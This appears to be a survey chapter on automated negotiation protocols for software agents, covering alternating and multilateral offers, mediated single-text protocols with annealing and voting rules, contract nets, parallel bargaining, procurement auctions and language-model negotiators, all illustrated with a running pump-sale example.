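The choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. In a single domain the Nash solution is fixed, so a smaller shortfall from it means a larger product of utilities, which Aydoğan and colleagues also measured. By that measure, SAOP led by between 0.03 and 0.22 in their scenarios, while AMCP led by only 0.0025 in Festen's.

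The agents' use of time is a more likely cause. Aydoğan and colleagues' agents made their largest concessions in the first few seconds, when AMOP's slow rounds did the most harm. Festen's agents took about two and a half minutes on average to agree, so they probably had time to make many offers before they had to concede much. They were also more sophisticated and may have benefited somewhat from seeing several offers at once, although Festen notes that they were not built to exploit the votes.

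The domains differed too. A space of 655,360 outcomes is too large to search by making random offers, so information about the other agents' preferences is more useful there than in a space of 2,304. But Festen changed both the agents and the domain, so the two experiments can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Aydoğan and colleagues propose repeating their comparison with a limit on rounds instead of time. This would remove the penalty for slow rounds, but it could favour AMOP because every AMOP round contains three offers, while their SAOP rounds averaged between 1.5 and 3. It would be fairer to allow the same number of offers under both protocols and have the agents concede according to the share of offers used.

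To settle the question, researchers would need to run both kinds of agent in both kinds of domain, once with a time limit and once with a limit on offers. If the simple agents did equally well under both protocols when they had the same number of offers, the time limit would explain SAOP's large lead. If the competition agents still did slightly better under AMOP in the small domains, the size of the Railway domain could not explain that advantage.

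The comparison would also need agents designed to learn from votes, since neither experiment included any. If even these agents did no better under AMOP with the same number of offers, the nine extra votes per round would be wasted.

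## Protocols with a mediator

Under SAOP and AMOP, the agents must write every offer themselves. An agent using MiCRO, for example, starts by ranking every possible outcome. That is easy for the pump sale's fifteen outcomes, but a contract with 100 optional clauses has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30, and no agent can rank them all. In a mediated protocol, a third party, usually another program, writes the proposals, so the agents only have to judge them.

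### The single-text protocol

Human mediators often work from a single draft, which they revise as the parties criticise it. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, turned this technique into a protocol for software agents:

1. The mediator generates a random contract, which becomes the current text.
2. It changes one clause at random and sends the new version to the agents.
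3. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
4. If everyone accepts, the new version becomes the current text. Otherwise the mediator discards it.
5. The mediator repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. The last text that everyone accepted is the agreement.

Any number of agents can vote. Each vote only requires an agent to compare two contracts, so it doesn't need to know its own ideal contract or guess what the others want.

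The mediator could instead ask the agents for their complete utility functions and calculate the best contract, much as the organiser of a combinatorial auction calculates the best allocation from bids on combinations of goods. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) presents mediation as a gradual alternative, in which the mediator asks for a little information at a time while it searches.

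### How step-by-step improvement gets stuck

*From Problems to Protocols* (Marsa-Maestre, Klein and colleagues, 2014) points out that an agent's utility function has a single peak if the issues are independent, but can have many peaks if the issues are interdependent, as with a chair and its matching table.

Suppose the pump contract can include two extra clauses, one requiring the seller to fit sensors to the pump and the other requiring it to maintain the pump remotely. Remote maintenance works well only if the pump has sensors.

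| Clauses in the contract | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensors only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Remote maintenance only | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If the current text has neither clause, adding just one makes both agents worse off. Agents that accept only improvements will reject either change and never reach the contract with both clauses. If the mediator starts from a random version, the agents reach the best contract only half the time.

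Changing two clauses at once would solve this example. But a contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four, and the mediator doesn't know how many clauses have to change together.

Klein and colleagues use the term "hill-climbers" for agents that accept only improvements. With a mediator that changed one clause at a time, these agents achieved on average 98% of the highest possible social welfare when the values of the clauses were independent, and 87% when they depended on each other in pairs.

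### Agents that accept worse contracts

Simulated annealing is a search method that accepts some steps downhill, especially early on, so that it can cross a valley to a higher peak. An agent that votes this way accepts a contract with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−L/T))

where L is the utility it would lose compared with the current text and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. The agent always accepts improvements, because L is then negative. As T approaches zero, it becomes a hill-climber.

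At a temperature of 0.1, the pump buyer would accept sensors alone 37% of the time and the seller 61%, so both would accept about 22% of the time. Adding remote maintenance would then benefit both. Once they had both clauses, they would agree to remove a clause less than 0.2% of the time. If the temperature had already fallen to 0.02, both would accept sensors alone about once in 1,800 attempts.

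Klein and colleagues tested the two kinds of agent on generated contracts with 100 optional clauses. For each agent, every pair of clauses raised or lowered the contract's value by a random amount of up to 1 if both were included. Each payoff in the table measures how close the final contract came to the best one for that agent.

| Pairing | Payoffs | Share of the highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
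| Two hill-climbers | 0.73 and 0.74 | 86% |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 0.99 and 0.51 | 86% |
| Two annealers | 0.84 each | 98% |

Two annealers do much better than two hill-climbers, but either annealer could do even better by switching to hill-climbing. The hill-climber rejects every change that harms it, while the annealer accepts almost anything at first, so the text moves towards the hill-climber's peak. Hill-climbing is also the better reply to a hill-climber, since annealing would earn only 0.51. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had annealed.

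The mediator adds little if the agents hill-climb. In a companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), agents that exchanged their own offers and conceded in small steps averaged 94% of the best possible result on interdependent issues. The article's example of that test uses 40-clause contracts, so the comparison with 86% is rough.

Klein and colleagues first tried to solve this by changing the agents' strategies. An annealer that started at a low temperature avoided being exploited, but welfare was only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers. They also tried a "tit-for-tat" agent, which begins as an annealer and becomes a hill-climber if the other agent turns out to be one. It can tell from how often the other agent accepts, but this takes several hundred proposals, and the agents had already settled 40% to 60% of the final welfare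 in the first 100.

| Agent's strategy | Payoff against a hill-climber | Payoff against an annealer | Payoff against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Annealing | 180 | 550 | 550 |
| Tit-for-tat | 340 | 550 | 550 |

They conclude that tit-for-tat reduces the dilemma without removing it. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging. Two tit-for-tat agents are in equilibrium, since switching to hill-climbing would lower an agent's payoff from 550 to 500. But two hill-climbers are also in equilibrium, so the agents would still need some reason to expect each other to cooperate.

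### Moving the risk to the mediator

Klein and colleagues preferred to let the mediator do the annealing. The agents can vote as hill-climbers, but the mediator sometimes adopts a contract they have rejected and continues from there, doing so less often as the negotiation goes on.

Plain votes to accept or reject did not work well, so the agents also marked each vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adopts any contract with a total of at least zero, so one agent's strong accept can override the other's weak reject. With these votes, welfare averaged about 99% of the maximum. The companion article reports that finer grades of vote brought no further gain.

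Strong votes give agents a reason to exaggerate. An agent that marks every vote as strong can override the other agent's weak rejections and avoid being overridden itself. Capping the number of strong votes didn't help, because a low cap lost useful information and a high cap let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end.

A parity rule did work. It prevents either agent from getting more than three overrides ahead of the other at any point in the negotiation.

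| Votes | Payoffs without the rule | Welfare | Payoffs with the rule | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.84 each | 99% | 0.84 each | 98% |
| One exaggerates | 0.93 for the exaggerator, 0.66 for the other | 93% | 0.78 for the exaggerator, 0.81 for the other | 92% |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 each | 92% | 0.79 each | 91% |

Under the rule, an agent does better by voting honestly, whatever the other agent does. Each override is used up once an agent makes it. The honest agent uses its overrides mostly on contracts that bring it a large gain, while the exaggerator wastes some on contracts that bring it a small one.

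Honesty has a small advantage against an exaggerator, 0.81 to 0.79, and the evidence comes from simulations. Klein and colleagues tested agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end, and left a formal proof for later work. A cleverer form of dishonesty might still do better than honesty.

Agents' incentives can reduce welfare much more under other mediated protocols. In *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations*, Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2010) analysed their own earlier protocol, in which agents send bids to a mediator that looks for a deal compatible with those bids. They measured the problem by the price of anarchy, the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. For Klein and colleagues' choice between hill-climbing and annealing, this ratio is 0.98/0.86, or about 1.14. In the bidding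 protocol it could be infinite, because agents that each chose their own best strategy could end up with no deal.

### Making agents accept a quota

Lang and Fink (2014), in *Learning from the Metaheuristics*, doubt that the parity rule would keep agents honest in larger groups, and point out that strong and weak votes reveal extra information. They propose a protocol that requires agents to accept a certain number of contracts:

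1. In each round, the mediator presents the current contract and 20 variants of it, each with one clause changed.
2. Each agent must accept a set share of them. In the tests with two or three agents, the quota fell from 75% in the first round to 5% in the last.
3. If all the agents accept the same contract, it becomes the current one. If they agree on several, the mediator picks one at random.

An agent that has to accept 15 contracts will usually have to accept some it dislikes, so the early rounds resemble annealing at a high temperature. By the last round, the agent can meet its quota by accepting only the current contract.

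Lang and Fink also tested a protocol based on genetic algorithms, which keep a pool of solutions instead of one. The mediator combines clauses from contracts that many agents accepted and makes a few random changes. An optional rule called elitism copies the most widely accepted contracts into the next round unchanged.

They ran both protocols on 100 random problems, again with 100 optional clauses, where pairs of clauses affected each other's value. For three agents, the table shows how far the final contracts were from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract, on a scale where 100% is an agent's utility from its own best contract.

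| Protocol | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing, unanimity, no quotas | 49.7% | 52.1% | 51.3% |
| Annealing, majority vote, no quotas | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Annealing, unanimity, quotas | 9.7% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Annealing, majority vote, quotas | 11.7% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Genetic, quotas | 19.3% | 21.4% | 21.9% |
| Genetic, quotas and elitism | 6.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

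Without quotas, a unanimity rule soon led to deadlock, and extra rounds made no difference. Majority voting broke the deadlock, but quotas with unanimity worked better given enough rounds. Lang and Fink suggest that combining quotas with majority voting makes acceptance too easy. The genetic protocol needed elitism because it otherwise kept losing good contracts.

Efficient contracts did not always divide the gains evenly. When the agents drew their utilities from differently shaped distributions, contracts under the annealing protocol with quotas were still within about 2% of the Pareto frontier, but their average distance from the Nash solution rose from 10% to 18%.

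Larger groups did worse. After 100,000 rounds, two agents using the annealing protocol reached about 99% of the highest welfare the researchers could find. Ten agents with quotas alone reached 73% after 10,000 rounds and 78% after 100,000. The genetic protocol did slightly worse with small groups, but its results declined much less as groups grew, probably because it could explore several parts of the contract space at once.

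All the agents in these tests voted honestly. Lang and Fink argue that this is rational, because an agent that must accept some bad contracts doesn't know which ones the others will reject, so it does best to accept the least bad. But the agents see which contract wins each round, so over thousands of rounds one of them could learn what the others dislike and fill its quota of acceptances with contracts they are sure to reject. The argument is even weaker when a buyer and a seller bargain over price, since each knows from the start what the other wants. Lang and Fink say that their results hardly carry over to such negotiations.

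### Telling the mediator more

A mediator that changes clauses at random produces many proposals that nobody wants. In *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker had agents tell the mediator whether each proposal was better than, worse than or as good as the previous one, so that it could learn their preferences.

Suppose a group is planning a holiday. If an agent reports that Barcelona is better than Paris, Paris is the same as Rome and Budapest is worse than Rome, the mediator can infer that it prefers Barcelona to Budapest. The mediator turns these rankings into estimated utilities and, for each issue, looks for the value that gives the highest product of all the agents' utilities. In one version of the protocol, the mediator then puts the resulting contracts to a vote.

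The researchers tested this on a party-planning problem with six issues and 3,072 outcomes. Five groups of agents each negotiated 100 times in every setting. With a limit of 50 rounds, the feedback protocols gave a higher average product of utilities than the single-text protocol with either hill-climbers or annealers. With 500 rounds, the annealers did better. The version with a final vote needed about 30 rounds, whatever the limit.

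Feedback is therefore most useful when time is short. The method also assumes that the issues are independent, because the mediator ranks the values of each issue separately. In the pump contract, sensors are good with remote maintenance and bad without it, so the mediator could not rank them consistently.

### Agreements that do not satisfy everyone

The mediator can also apply a weaker standard than unanimity. *Consensus Policy Based Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and Klein, in the workshop proceedings *ACAN2011*, 2011) lets the designer choose how much the least satisfied agents count. Each agent scores every proposed contract from 0 to 1. The mediator sorts the scores from highest to lowest and weights each by its position. With seven agents, one setting weights all the scores equally, a stricter one gives the lowest score 37% of the weight, and the strictest tested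 gives it about 95%. At the other extreme, only the highest score counts.

The experiments used seven agents and two issues, with 100 negotiations of up to 50 rounds for each setting. In one scenario, four agents wanted similar contracts and the other three wanted something very different. A mediator that maximised the sum of utilities usually gave the best-off agent a utility of about 0.7. Roughly half the agents got that much and the rest got nothing. When only the highest score counted, the best-off agent got its ideal contract about 98% of the time. Stricter settings satisfied more agents but gave the best-off agent less.

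These tests also assumed that agents score contracts honestly. Under the strictest setting, which protects minorities best, an agent that gave zero to every contract but its favourite would have something close to a veto, so this setting may also be the easiest to abuse.

### Trust, privacy and messages

A mediator that can ignore votes could favour one side, and an agent that keeps losing can't easily tell bias from bad luck. Lang and Fink suggest the agents could run the mediator's published code themselves, with a shared source of random numbers. The agents would then have to show each other their votes, which gives up one of the main benefits of a mediator.

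Even a trustworthy mediator learns a lot about an agent's preferences. Lang and Fink prove that the mediator can't work out an agent's complete ranking of contracts if the contract space is large enough, as it was in their tests. This guarantee is weak because a utility function like the ones they used is fully described by 5,050 numbers, one for each clause and each pair of clauses. A mediator that has seen an agent vote on two million proposals could probably estimate most of these numbers, at least relative to one another.

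Klein and colleagues' companion article describes how two agents can negotiate without the mediator. They take turns proposing a change to one clause, and the other votes. If a change has a negative total score, a dice roll that both agents can see decides whether to adopt it. Each agent starts with two tokens and must give one to the other whenever it overrides a rejection. The results were as good as with the annealing mediator, at 99% of the maximum, but took only about 200 exchanges instead of 2,500 mediated proposals. The saving makes sense because agents propose changes they want, whereas the mediator proposes them at random.

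Romero, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mediated and Unmediated Agent-Based Negotiation in Wi-Fi Channel Assignment*, found a similar saving in a more realistic problem. Their agents had to assign one of 11 channels to each of 40 Wi-Fi access points in a block of flats so that the networks interfered as little as possible. With a mediator, annealing agents voted on 3,000 proposals. Without one, the agents first searched privately for good assignments, then negotiated for up to 50 rounds. Pairs used alternating offers, and groups of four used a protocol similar to AMOP that also allows agreements among only some of the agents.

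Romero and colleagues report 3,000 messages with a mediator and 50 without, but the first figure counts proposals and the second counts rounds. With four agents, 50 rounds contain up to 200 offers and 800 votes, while 3,000 mediated proposals require 12,000 votes. If offers, proposals and votes all count as messages, the protocol with a mediator uses about 15 times as many, rather than the 60 times implied by the reported figures.

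They also conclude that removing the mediator does not reduce performance. This holds for two agents, where total network speed with and without the mediator differed by less than 1%. With four agents, total speed was higher under the mediated protocol, by 7% in a building with two devices per access point and by 10% with four. (The results for six devices are identical to those for four, probably by mistake.) The unmediated agents could also estimate each other's utilities from the approximate positions of the devices, and firms negotiating a contract would lack such information.

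### Language models as mediators

A language model could write sensible proposals from the start, without thousands of random changes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system that follows the single-text approach in ordinary language. The parties state their claims, and the mediator uses the facts of the case to draft a proposal that covers the disputed points, the relevant law and a solution. The parties then agree, object or suggest alternatives until they settle, clearly fail to agree or run out of rounds.

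The mediator in *ProMediate* (2025) guides a discussion among several parties, with instructions to give everyone an equal chance to speak, sum up where they agree and disagree, keep track of time and take no sides. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents vote on every proposal without a mediator, and the first proposal to get the required number of votes becomes the agreement.

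Mediators that choose their own words need fewer proposals, but it is harder to check whether they are taking sides. Agents can verify the parity rule by counting overrides, but they have no comparable test for these mediators. The parties also explain their positions to the mediator in full sentences, which can reveal far more than a vote.

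## One agent facing many: parallel negotiations, contract nets and auctions

In the multiparty protocols described so far, all the agents seek a single shared agreement. A buyer with several possible suppliers needs a deal with only one of them, so a supplier that holds out for a high price can lose the sale to a rival.

Suppose the pump buyer would again pay up to €1,400, and three sellers can each deliver the same pump in one week. Supplying it would cost seller A €1,040, seller B €1,100 and seller C €1,250. The sale creates the most value if A makes it, whatever the price. The buyer can call for bids, bargain with all three sellers at once or hold an auction.

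### The Contract Net

Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net in 1980 as a way for cooperating computers, such as those in a network of sensors, to share out tasks. The agent with a task to assign is the manager, and the others are possible contractors:

1. The manager sends a call for proposals that describes the task.
2. Each contractor sends a proposal or declines.
3. The manager awards the task to the contractor with the best proposal and rejects the others.
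4. The contractor reports when it has finished, or cancels if it cannot do the work.

A contractor can also divide its task and act as manager for the parts. With three sellers, the buyer needs only nine messages to place its order: three calls, three replies and three decisions.

Cooperating agents have no reason to misstate their costs, so A would ask for €1,040 and win. Self-interested sellers will ask for more than their costs, because the winner is paid its asking price. How much more depends on what they believe about their rivals. If each seller thinks the others' costs are equally likely to be anywhere from €1,000 to €1,400, there is an equilibrium in which each adds a third of the gap between its cost and €1,400. A asks for €1,160, B for €1,200 and C for €1,300. At €1,160, A has an 81% chance of beating two such rivals and expects a profit of about €97. Asking for €1,200 would raise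 its margin from €120 to €160, but its chance of winning would fall to 56% and its expected profit to €90.

The original protocol gives contractors one chance to bid. The standards body FIPA later defined an iterated version, in which the manager can reject some proposals and ask the remaining contractors for new ones.

Smith's protocol also has no penalty for cancelling, so a self-interested contractor can bid for every task and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension in which the agents agree beforehand on what a contractor must pay if it withdraws.

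### Bargaining with several sellers at once

The buyer can instead run a separate alternating-offers negotiation with each seller at the same time. If it dealt with them one at a time, it might have to refuse A's price without knowing whether B would do better. Parallel talks avoid this, but they can lead to duplicate purchases. If the buyer offers all three sellers €1,150 and both A and B accept, then under ordinary alternating offers it has bought two pumps.

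Williams, Robu and colleagues (2012), in *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains*, use a protocol in which acceptance is provisional. After one agent accepts, the other has to confirm before the agreement becomes binding, and until then either can end the talks without penalty. The buyer can therefore confirm its deal with A and end its talks with B. An agent could abuse the confirmation step by delaying while it looks for a better deal, so agents are expected to answer within a few seconds.

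An agent may also want to leave an agreement after confirming it. Suppose only B accepts €1,150, because A is still asking for more. The buyer confirms the deal with B and keeps negotiating with A, which then lowers its price to €1,090. Without a right to withdraw, the buyer would have to ignore this offer or wait until the deadline to commit to anyone, by which time the sellers might have found other customers.

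But if withdrawal were free, no agreement would bind anyone. B might turn away other customers and then lose the sale over a difference of €1. A penalty discourages withdrawals that bring only a small gain. Suppose a buyer that withdraws must pay B €50, the profit B would have made. The buyer then gains by switching only if another seller charges less than €1,100, which is B's own cost. A can afford to do this and C can't, so the buyer switches only to a seller that can supply the pump more cheaply than B. A smaller penalty could lead to wasteful switching, while a much larger one could keep the buyer with B even though A's costs are lower. In practice, however, only B knows how much profit it would lose, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

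### How much parallel bargaining gains

Williams and colleagues designed an agent for these negotiations. In each one, it uses the opponent's offers to predict how the opponent will concede. A coordinating program combines the predictions, chooses the best time to settle and sets a target utility for the talks. Once the agent has a deal, it looks only for offers worth at least 10% more than that deal and the withdrawal penalty combined.

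They tested it in GENIUS against two to seven opponents at a time, drawn from the finalists of ANAC 2011. The scenarios had six to eight issues and between 15,625 and 390,625 possible outcomes. The original scenarios were too easy when an agent needed only one generous opponent, so the researchers gave the two sides opposite preferences on every issue. Each negotiation lasted up to three minutes, and withdrawing carried a penalty of 0.1 in utility. Opponents left at random, as if they had reached a deal elsewhere, at a rate that would leave an average of one opponent by the deadline. Each strategy took part in 315 negotiations for each number of opponents.

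The new agent's average utility was 13% to 26% higher than that of an earlier strategy by Nguyen and Jennings, and the gap grew with the number of opponents. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the gap was 25% to 49%. The overall average counted failed negotiations as zero, so the new agent must have failed more often and made up for it with better deals. Its average utility was also 20% to 48% higher than that of an agent that made random offers above a fixed threshold.

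A version of the agent that set a separate target for each opponent did no better than one that used the same target for all. The right to withdraw also mattered little. When the researchers made the penalty for withdrawing infinite, average utility fell by at most 0.04, and the random agent, which sometimes accepted poor deals early on, lost the most. This is weak evidence about withdrawal in general, because the agent ignored the option when planning its targets and the experiment modelled rival buyers only as random departures. In a real market, sellers might withdraw too, and the right to withdraw could be worth more or cause more damage.

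### Proposal order and competition

*Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2016) shows how rational agents would negotiate price in parallel if they knew each other's limits, deadlines and discount factors. The buyer makes offers to all the sellers at once, then they all reply at once, and a deal again needs confirmation. In equilibrium, the buyer can do no better than to offer every seller the same price.

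The next table applies their solution to the pump. The buyer makes the first offer, all the agents have the same deadline, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

| Offers allowed | Who would make the last offer | Price if A is the only seller | Price with all three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer | €1,040 | €1,040 |
| 2 | sellers | €1,364 | €1,094 |
| 3 | buyer | €1,072 | €1,072 |
| 20 | sellers | €1,234 | €1,094 |
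| 21 | buyer | €1,190 | €1,094 |

If A were alone and had the last offer, it could ask for €1,400. With rivals, it can't ask for more than €1,100, because B would undercut any higher price. With two offers allowed, the buyer can therefore offer €1,094 at once, which is worth as much to A as waiting a round for €1,100. The right to make the last offer still matters when there is time for only a few offers, but with longer deadlines, competition limits the price before the last offer can affect it.

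More generally, An and colleagues found that the price always lies between the two lowest seller costs. An agent's bargaining power rises with the number of agents it could trade with and falls with the number of competitors on its own side. In many cases the second-cheapest seller is the only other seller that affects the price, and only through its cost. Parallel talks can also get the buyer a lower price than talking to one seller at a time with the right to switch. If two sellers have the same cost, parallel bargaining brings the price down to that cost, while a buyer that can talk to only one at a time pays more.

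### Why honest bids win second-price auctions

When a buyer runs a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the seller with the lowest sealed bid wins and the buyer pays the second-lowest bid. If the sellers bid their true costs, A wins and receives €1,100.

A's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Let p be the lower of its two rivals' bids. A should want to win if p is above €1,040 and lose if p is below it. A bid of €1,040 achieves this for every possible p, and other bids can only do worse:

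- If A bids €1,120, the result changes only when p is between €1,040 and €1,120. A then misses a profitable sale. In this example p is €1,100, so A would lose a profit of €60.
- If A bids €1,000, the result changes only when p is between €1,000 and €1,040. A then has to supply the pump at a loss.

Truthful bidding is therefore A's best strategy whatever it believes about its rivals. In the Contract Net, A had to estimate their costs to choose its margin, and in the double auction between one buyer and one seller, both had a reason to misstate their values.

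The buyer can get the same result with open bidding by starting at €1,400 and lowering the price until only one seller is left. C drops out at €1,250 and B at €1,100, so A sells at €1,100 without revealing that it would have gone lower. In the sealed version, whoever opens the bids learns A's cost. A buyer who opens them could also invent a rival bid of €1,045 and pay A only that, so the sellers need an auctioneer they trust or some way to check the bids.

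| Rules | Price the buyer pays A | What the agents need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Contract Net, cooperating sellers | €1,040 | Their own costs |
| Contract Net, self-interested sellers | €1,160 | How likely each possible rival cost is |
| Parallel alternating offers, long deadline, buyer opens | €1,094 | Everyone's limits, deadlines and discount factors |
| Second-price auction | €1,100 | Their own costs |

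The €60 difference between the auction and the competitive Contract Net depends on B's cost. Under the beliefs assumed earlier, A would receive €1,160 on average when it won under either set of rules. If B's cost had been €1,220, the buyer would have paid more in the auction than in the Contract Net.

An and colleagues point out that the buyer never pays more in their bargaining model than in a second-price auction. But that result assumes everyone knows everyone else's costs, and the auction produces almost the same price here without this information.

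### An extra bidder or a better negotiator

A buyer with limited resources could spend them on a better negotiating agent or on finding another seller. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, showed that under certain assumptions the extra bidder is worth more, even when the alternative is perfect bargaining. They wrote mainly about selling a company but note that the same reasoning applies to procurement. The following example adapts theirs to the pump buyer.

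Suppose a buyer would pay up to €1,400, and the only seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from €1,000 to €1,400. The buyer's best option is a single final offer of €1,200, which the seller accepts half the time, so the buyer gains €100 on average. Now suppose there are two such sellers, but the buyer has no bargaining power and must hold an auction and accept the result. The price is the higher of the two costs, about €1,267 on average, so the buyer gains about €133.

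The next table extends the calculation to more sellers. In the "best limit" column, the buyer refuses to pay more than €1,200, the best limit in this example for any number of sellers.

| Sellers | Buyer's average gain, no price limit | Buyer's average gain, best limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €100 |
| 2 | €133 | €167 |
| 3 | €200 | €213 |
| 4 | €240 | €245 |

The proof uses an idea from the theory of monopoly. If the buyer raises its price limit slightly to include sellers with a cost of c, it gains €1,400 − c from each, but it pays more to all sellers with lower costs. In this example, the net effect is proportional to €2,400 − 2c, which can be called the seller's marginal value. The buyer's average gain equals the average marginal value of the seller it buys from.

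1. Marginal value ranges from €400 for the cheapest possible seller to −€400 for the most expensive, with an average of zero.
2. With one seller, the limit of €1,200 excludes every seller with a negative marginal value.
3. With two sellers and no limit, the auction selects the one with the lower cost, which also has the higher marginal value.
4. If the first seller's marginal value is positive, adding a second seller can only improve the result. If it is negative, the perfect bargainer buys nothing and gains nothing. The auction brings at least the second seller's marginal value, which is zero on average.

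The general result is that an auction with one more bidder beats any negotiation with the original bidders. It assumes that the bidders are alike in advance, are indifferent to risk and have independent private information, and that marginal value falls steadily as cost rises. If the bidders' information is correlated, the auction still beats standard ways of selling, but in theory a more elaborate scheme could do better.

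The extra bidder must also be serious. In the pump example, the auction with two sellers beats perfect bargaining with one only if there is at least a 75% chance that the second can supply the pump for less than €1,400. Bulow and Klemperer also ignore the cost of finding bidders. Their later paper, *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (2009), examines sales in which taking part is costly. In these sales, it is always more efficient to have potential buyers decide one after another whether to enter, but a simultaneous auction usually earns the seller more.

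These results concern only the price of a fixed item. The perfect bargainer in the comparison can't suggest a different delivery date or a cheaper design, so the theorem leaves out much of what makes negotiation useful.

### Auctions and negotiations over several issues

*A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* notes that firms in the same industry often choose differently between the two methods. *Procurement Auctions and Negotiations* (Wu and Kersten, 2017) compared them for contracts with more than one issue. Business students played transport firms competing for a one-year contract with a milk producer. The contract covered a standard rate, a rush rate and a penalty for delay, which could be combined in 3,375 ways.

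The laboratory experiment included 28 auctions and 23 negotiations, each lasting up to 50 minutes. In the auctions, software applied the buyer's rules and showed each supplier the current winning bid and the bids that supplier could make next, without directly revealing the buyer's preferences. In the negotiations, a graduate student played the buyer and exchanged offers and messages privately with each supplier.

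| Laboratory averages | Auctions | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Bids or offers per supplier | 6.61 | 3.57 |
| Buyer's profit | 75.82 | 47.13 |
| Winning supplier's profit | −7.82 | 23.39 |

Buyers did much better in the auctions, and the average winning supplier made a loss. If the two profit scales are comparable, the combined profit was almost the same, about 68 in auctions and 71 in negotiations, so the choice of method mainly affected who got the money. Wu and Kersten found that negotiated contracts came closer to the highest possible combined utility and divided the gains more evenly. Auction contracts were closer to being Pareto optimal, because suppliers had conceded so much that few changes could have helped one side without hurting the other.

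An online experiment with 17 auctions and 38 negotiations, lasting up to ten days, produced smaller differences in profit in the same direction. Neither experiment found a significant difference in how quickly the parties settled. But the auction rounds had a fixed length, so these results are weak evidence of how fast either method could be.

Wu and Kersten attribute the suppliers' losses to time pressure and strong competition. A program that never bids below its cost would avoid these losses, so auctions between software agents might favour the buyer less. Real firms that won at a loss might also try to cancel the contract or do poorer work, so the buyer's apparent gain would depend on how well it could enforce the terms.

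Suppliers could also see the best bid in the auctions, but in the negotiations they heard about better offers only from the buyer and could dismiss them as bluffs. *Competition, Transparency, and Reciprocity* describes a way to separate the effect of this difference in information from the other effects, by adding negotiations in which the system automatically shows every supplier the best offer so far.

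In An (2010), *Automated Negotiation for Complex Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, software agents leased computing resources in a simulated cloud market. Negotiating both the price and the penalty for withdrawing produced higher social welfare than fixed prices or combinatorial auctions. This is compatible with Bulow and Klemperer's result, which concerns the seller's revenue rather than the total gain to all participants.

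### When bargaining is the better choice

Bargaining has the clearest advantage when there are few serious rivals. If B left the market, a second-price auction between A and C would cost the buyer €1,250 unless it set a price limit. In parallel talks, the buyer could pay A about €1,211 if the agents knew each other's limits and had no deadline. C's cost is too high to put much pressure on A, so the buyer does better by relying on its own ability to refuse and make a counter-offer.

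Auctions also become harder to design as the number of issues grows, because the buyer needs a rule for comparing different kinds of bid. For the pump, it could announce that it will compare bids by adding €300 to the price for each extra week of waiting. A bid of €1,250 with delivery in one week would then beat €1,100 with delivery in two. But every seller would also learn how much the buyer would pay to avoid a week's delay. Wu and Kersten note that firms rarely want to disclose their preferences like this. In private talks, the buyer can find out what each seller could offer before revealing how much it values earlier delivery.

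Sometimes the parties have to work out the specification together. A buyer may not know that a seller could fit sensors and maintain the pump remotely, so it can't ask for bids on that contract or decide in advance how to score them. An and colleagues report that negotiation remains the preferred method when the parties can't define a product's features clearly, or when reputation and future business matter as well as price. The buyer could first discuss the design with several sellers and then ask all of them to bid on it. But a seller that expects its rivals to bid on its idea has less reason to suggest it, and may do so only if the buyer agrees to negotiate with it alone.

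## Structured offers and free conversation between language-model agents

When a buyer and a seller still have to work out what they are trading, such as a pump with sensors and remote maintenance, they need a way to discuss it. The agents in most of the earlier experiments could send only offers, votes or bids in a fixed format. Agents built on large language models can read and write ordinary sentences, so a designer can let them chat until they agree, limit them to formal offers, or allow both and make only the formal offers binding.

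In free conversation, a seller can suggest terms that nobody had put on the list of issues, but it can be hard to tell what the agents have agreed. A seller who writes that €1,250 might be possible for a quick decision could be making an offer, floating an idea or describing the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents separate software commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. A program can then record the price and the acceptance without interpreting the conversation. *Used Car Salesbots?* uses a similar design with models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each reply contains a message and a separate field for naming a price or ending the talks.

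### What the communication standards leave open

Two widely used standards connect language-model agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, links an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other, hand over tasks and exchange messages. Neither is a negotiation protocol. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that both standards cover how messages travel but do nothing to make a negotiation efficient or hard to manipulate. For example, A2A tracks whether a task is in progress or complete but has no rule about whose turn it is to make an offer.

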